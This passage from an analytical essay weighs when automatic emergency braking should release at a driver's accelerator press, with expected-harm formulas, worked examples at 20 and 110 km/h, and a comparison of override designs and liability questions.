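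The same approach gives a simple rule for a hard press of the accelerator during automatic braking. Let p be the probability that the car will hit something if it releases the brakes. (A driver who has room to steer around the obstacle therefore counts as being in no danger.) Let L be the extra harm from releasing the brakes when the danger is real, and F the extra harm from holding them when it is false. Releasing does less expected harm when:

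p × L < (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged:

p < F ÷ (F + L)

If wrongly releasing the brakes and wrongly keeping them on are equally harmful, the car should release them whenever the probability that the danger is real is below 50%. If wrongly releasing them is nine times as harmful, the car should release them only when that probability is below 10%.

The press itself may change p. By Bayes' rule, using odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

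odds after the press = odds before × P(press if the danger is real) ÷ P(press if it is false)

Suppose 80% of a car's emergency braking is justified, which gives odds of 4 to 1. If drivers press the accelerator twenty times as often when the braking is unjustified, a press cuts the odds to 0.2 to 1, or a 17% probability that the braking is justified. If they press equally often either way, the probability stays at 80%, and the press should not change what the car does.

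If the driver presses the accelerator 0.3 seconds after the braking starts, the press is too early to be a response to it. It is therefore hardly evidence that the braking is false, though it is weak evidence if the driver's foot was already going down to pull out into a clear lane. A press after a second or two could be a correction and may deserve more weight.

### The rule at 20 and 110 km/h

The inputs are illustrative. Harm is the square of the impact speed in km/h, divided by 100. The brakes deliver 9 m/s² and the motor 4 m/s². There is a 30% chance that another car is following 0.8 seconds behind, with a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react.

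In a car travelling at 20 km/h, automatic emergency braking starts at a time to collision of 1.1 seconds. The driver presses the accelerator 0.3 seconds later, when the car has slowed to 10 km/h. If the danger is real, holding the brakes prevents the collision. If the brakes are released, the car hits the obstacle at 10 km/h if it coasts, or at 25 km/h if the motor gives full power. If the danger is false and the brakes stay on, the vehicle following closely behind hits the car at 20 km/h.

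A car is travelling at 110 km/h when automatic emergency braking starts, 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision. One second later, when the car has slowed to 78 km/h, the driver presses the accelerator. If the system keeps braking, the car hits the obstacle at 38 km/h. If it releases the brakes, the car hits at 78 km/h when coasting or 90 km/h at full power. If the danger is false and the system keeps braking, the vehicle behind hits the car at a closing speed of 39 km/h.

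| Situation | Chance of a close follower | Release below this probability, if the car then coasts | The same, with full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h, stationary car ahead | 30% | 53% | 16% |
| 20 km/h, pedestrian ahead | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 110 km/h, stationary car ahead | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| 20 km/h, stationary car ahead | 100% | 79% | 40% |
| 20 km/h, pedestrian ahead | 100% | 27% | 6% |
| 110 km/h, stationary car ahead | 100% | 25% | 18% |

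*The pedestrian rows count an impact as ten times as harmful as one with a car at the same speed.*

High speed alone is not a reason to obey the driver, because it worsens both the collision ahead and the one from behind. Tesla's warning about rear-end collisions above 70 km/h leaves out the collision ahead. A heavy vehicle behind changes the result more than speed does. If a lorry were certain to be close behind, and its impact counted three times as much, the coasting threshold at 110 km/h would rise from 25% to 50%.

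At 20 km/h the press comes too early to be a correction. If the danger was 80% likely to be real before the press, it is still 80% likely afterwards, and the car should hold the brakes in every row, though only by a narrow margin in the row that most favours releasing them.

At 110 km/h, whether the car should obey a hard press depends on how drivers behave. Hard presses would have to be about 40 times as common during false braking as during justified braking to lower the probability that the braking is justified from 80% to below the 9% threshold. If another vehicle were certain to be close behind, about 12 times would be enough. If only half of the braking were justified to begin with, the required ratios would be about 10 and 3.

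In Lee and colleagues' simulator, abrupt presses coincided with 0.7% of warnings. If the same rate held during justified braking, drivers would need to press in about 29% of false activations to meet the stricter condition, or 9% to meet the easier one. Both rates are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the actual rate.

### Releasing the brakes without adding power

In every row of the table, releasing the brakes is harder to justify if the car also applies full power. Full power raises the speed of a real collision but does little to help a driver whose car has braked unnecessarily. In both examples, coasting is enough to keep the car behind from hitting the driver's car. A car can therefore obey the driver by releasing the brakes and still withhold most of the power.

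Suppose a car has slowed to 8.5 km/h, as in Paris, when the brakes release. If the software limits acceleration to 1 m/s² for three seconds, the car reaches 19 km/h and covers 12 metres. At 4 m/s² it reaches 52 km/h and covers 25 metres. With the lower limit, the driver has three seconds to notice the mistake while a crash would still be fairly mild.

Limiting power also leaves little for a driver escaping a real threat, such as an approaching train. A time limit alone may not be enough, because a driver frozen on the accelerator gets full power when the limit expires. Requiring the driver to release the pedal before full power returns would avoid that.

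### Designs between obedience and refusal

Several designs can be combined with limited power, and each swaps one error for another:

| Design | Error it prevents | Error it adds | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit power after an override | A surge toward a real obstacle | Slow escape from another danger | Tests from a standstill or creeping under Regulation 175, not after AEB |
| Ignore the pedal for the first second | Cancellation by a reflex or a foot already moving | Up to a second more of false braking | No direct test |
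| Require a second press | Cancellation by a foot that stays on the wrong pedal | Delay for a driver who is right | No direct test |
| Refuse at low speed, permit at high speed | Mistaken overrides in town | Blocked corrections just below the cut-off | No direct test |
| Refuse more firmly when sensors are confident | Cancellation of well-founded braking | Stubborn refusal when the sensors are confidently wrong | Simulator tests of steering |
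| Brake again if the obstacle remains | A crash after a brief mistaken press | Repeated braking for the same false target | No direct test |
| Signal clearly that the car is braking | Mistaking AEB for something else | Distraction or surprise | Sounds used in steering tests, but not tested separately |

A delay costs less than it might seem to. If both cars brake equally hard, a driver can still avoid being hit from behind by releasing the brakes before:

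latest useful release = (gap in seconds × speed) ÷ (follower's reaction time × deceleration)

With the same vehicle following, the driver has 2.3 seconds to correct false braking at 110 km/h, 1.4 seconds at 70 km/h and 0.4 seconds at 20 km/h. On a motorway, the car could ignore the pedal for one second and still leave the driver time to correct the braking. Below about 49 km/h, a driver who needs a second to react would be too late to prevent a rear-end collision even if the car obeyed the pedal, so refusing the override does little extra harm.

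This is a better argument for a speed-dependent rule than crash severity is, but it doesn't determine the cut-off. The figure would be about 35 km/h if the follower were 1.1 seconds behind, or 81 km/h if the follower took two seconds to react. A car that refused at low speed would also have to return control of the accelerator soon after stopping, or it would strand the driver.

Requiring drivers to lift off and press again addresses a different mistake, holding down the wrong pedal. Under this rule, the car would have ignored the long presses in Schmidt's start-up cases. The rule wouldn't help if a driver pumped the wrong pedal. It also relies on a driver with a lorry behind knowing, or quickly discovering, that the first press doesn't count.

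A heavier accelerator pedal would be the closest equivalent to soft steering protection, but it seems a poor defence against pedal error. A driver who believes their foot is on the brake expects resistance and is likely to push harder. Even in steering, a frightened adult can easily overpower the stiffest setting in Muslim and Itoh's experiments, 9.6 newton metres, which amounted to only about 50 newtons at the rim of the simulator's wheel.

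Muslim and Itoh also tested a system that varied its authority. It stiffened the wheel by different amounts when the driver could have seen the other car, and took over the steering only when that car was in the blind spot. Drivers had 5 collisions in 40 encounters, compared with 10 with soft protection and none with hard protection, and they trusted it more than the fully hard system. Because the system varied its authority according to the hazard's position, the result is only indirect evidence for varying it according to sensor confidence. Cars already calculate such confidence, as the Philadelphia Ford's records show.

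Better information about the driver would also help, and Inagaki and Itoh argue that software should infer intention from gaze and body movement as well as from the pedals and steering. Itoh, Horikome and Inagaki (2013), in *Effectiveness and driver acceptance of a semi-autonomous forward obstacle collision avoidance system*, tested a car that steered around an obstacle by itself if the driver only braked. It treated the braking as a sign that the driver wanted to avoid the obstacle. The system improved safety in the simulator, and drivers accepted it. Pressing the brake shows the driver's intention much more clearly than pressing the accelerator, but pressing the accelerator while steering toward an empty lane might be nearly as clear.

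In the earlier example at 50 km/h, resuming the braking helped because the driver soon let go of the pedal. If the driver keeps the pedal down, the renewed braking ends at once unless the software stops counting that press as an override. But if the driver must press again to cancel the braking, a persistent false target becomes a nuisance, and a danger on a fast road. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the obstacle before braking again would reduce that risk.

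A clear signal could keep drivers from mistaking AEB for regenerative braking. Muslim and Itoh's systems signaled each intervention with a 0.35-second sound, which is longer than the braking in Paris lasted. At 20 km/h, hard braking stops a car in 0.6 seconds, before a driver can act on any signal. A message such as "automatic braking" would be more useful on a fast road, and after the brakes release, when the driver is deciding what to do next.

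Training helped considerably in the simulator. In Muslim and Itoh's third experiment, 42 drivers had 77 collisions in 168 encounters without assistance. With the variable system, they had 26 on their first day, 8 on the next and none on the last, after practical training. But they met the same four kinds of hazard each day, so they could have learned to expect them. Also, few car buyers will spend several sessions in a simulator.

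### Responsibility when the car refuses

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan note that a strict reading would rule out automatic braking altogether. An amendment in force since 2016 accepts systems that meet UN vehicle rules, or that the driver can override or switch off. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that it is wise to blame people merely for having formal authority they had no time to use. By that standard, the right to cancel automatic emergency braking does little to make a driver responsible for what happens in the first half second.

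*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour of the Driver?* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a related worry among Japanese regulators, who feared that drivers would stop paying attention if a car handled every emergency. At that time, emergency braking systems in Japan were designed to soften collisions, not prevent them. Inagaki thinks drivers are unlikely to rely heavily on automatic emergency braking, because they rarely see it work and gain only a few seconds from trusting it. The same reasoning suggests that refusing an override would not make many drivers careless.

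Refusing an override shifts responsibility toward the manufacturer. If a car brakes for a shadow, ignores the driver's press on the accelerator and is hit by a lorry, the recorded pedal position supports the driver. The same record counts against a driver whose car obeyed a mistaken press, as it has in Katy. *Design for Driving Automation and Legal Systems Conforming to Characteristic Features* (Inagaki, 2020) reports on a project that considered criminal responsibility for crashes after a takeover request. A refused override is the reverse problem, because the driver asks for control and doesn't get it.

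Manufacturers may therefore have a financial reason to make their systems obey the driver more often than safety justifies. Suppose a company bears the full cost of a wrongful refusal but only a third of the cost of a crash after the driver overrides the system, roughly the share that the Key Largo jury assigned to Tesla. In the 110 km/h example with a 30% chance of a close follower, a threshold of 9% minimises total harm, but one of about 23% minimises the company's costs. Between those two figures, releasing the brakes saves the manufacturer money but increases total harm.
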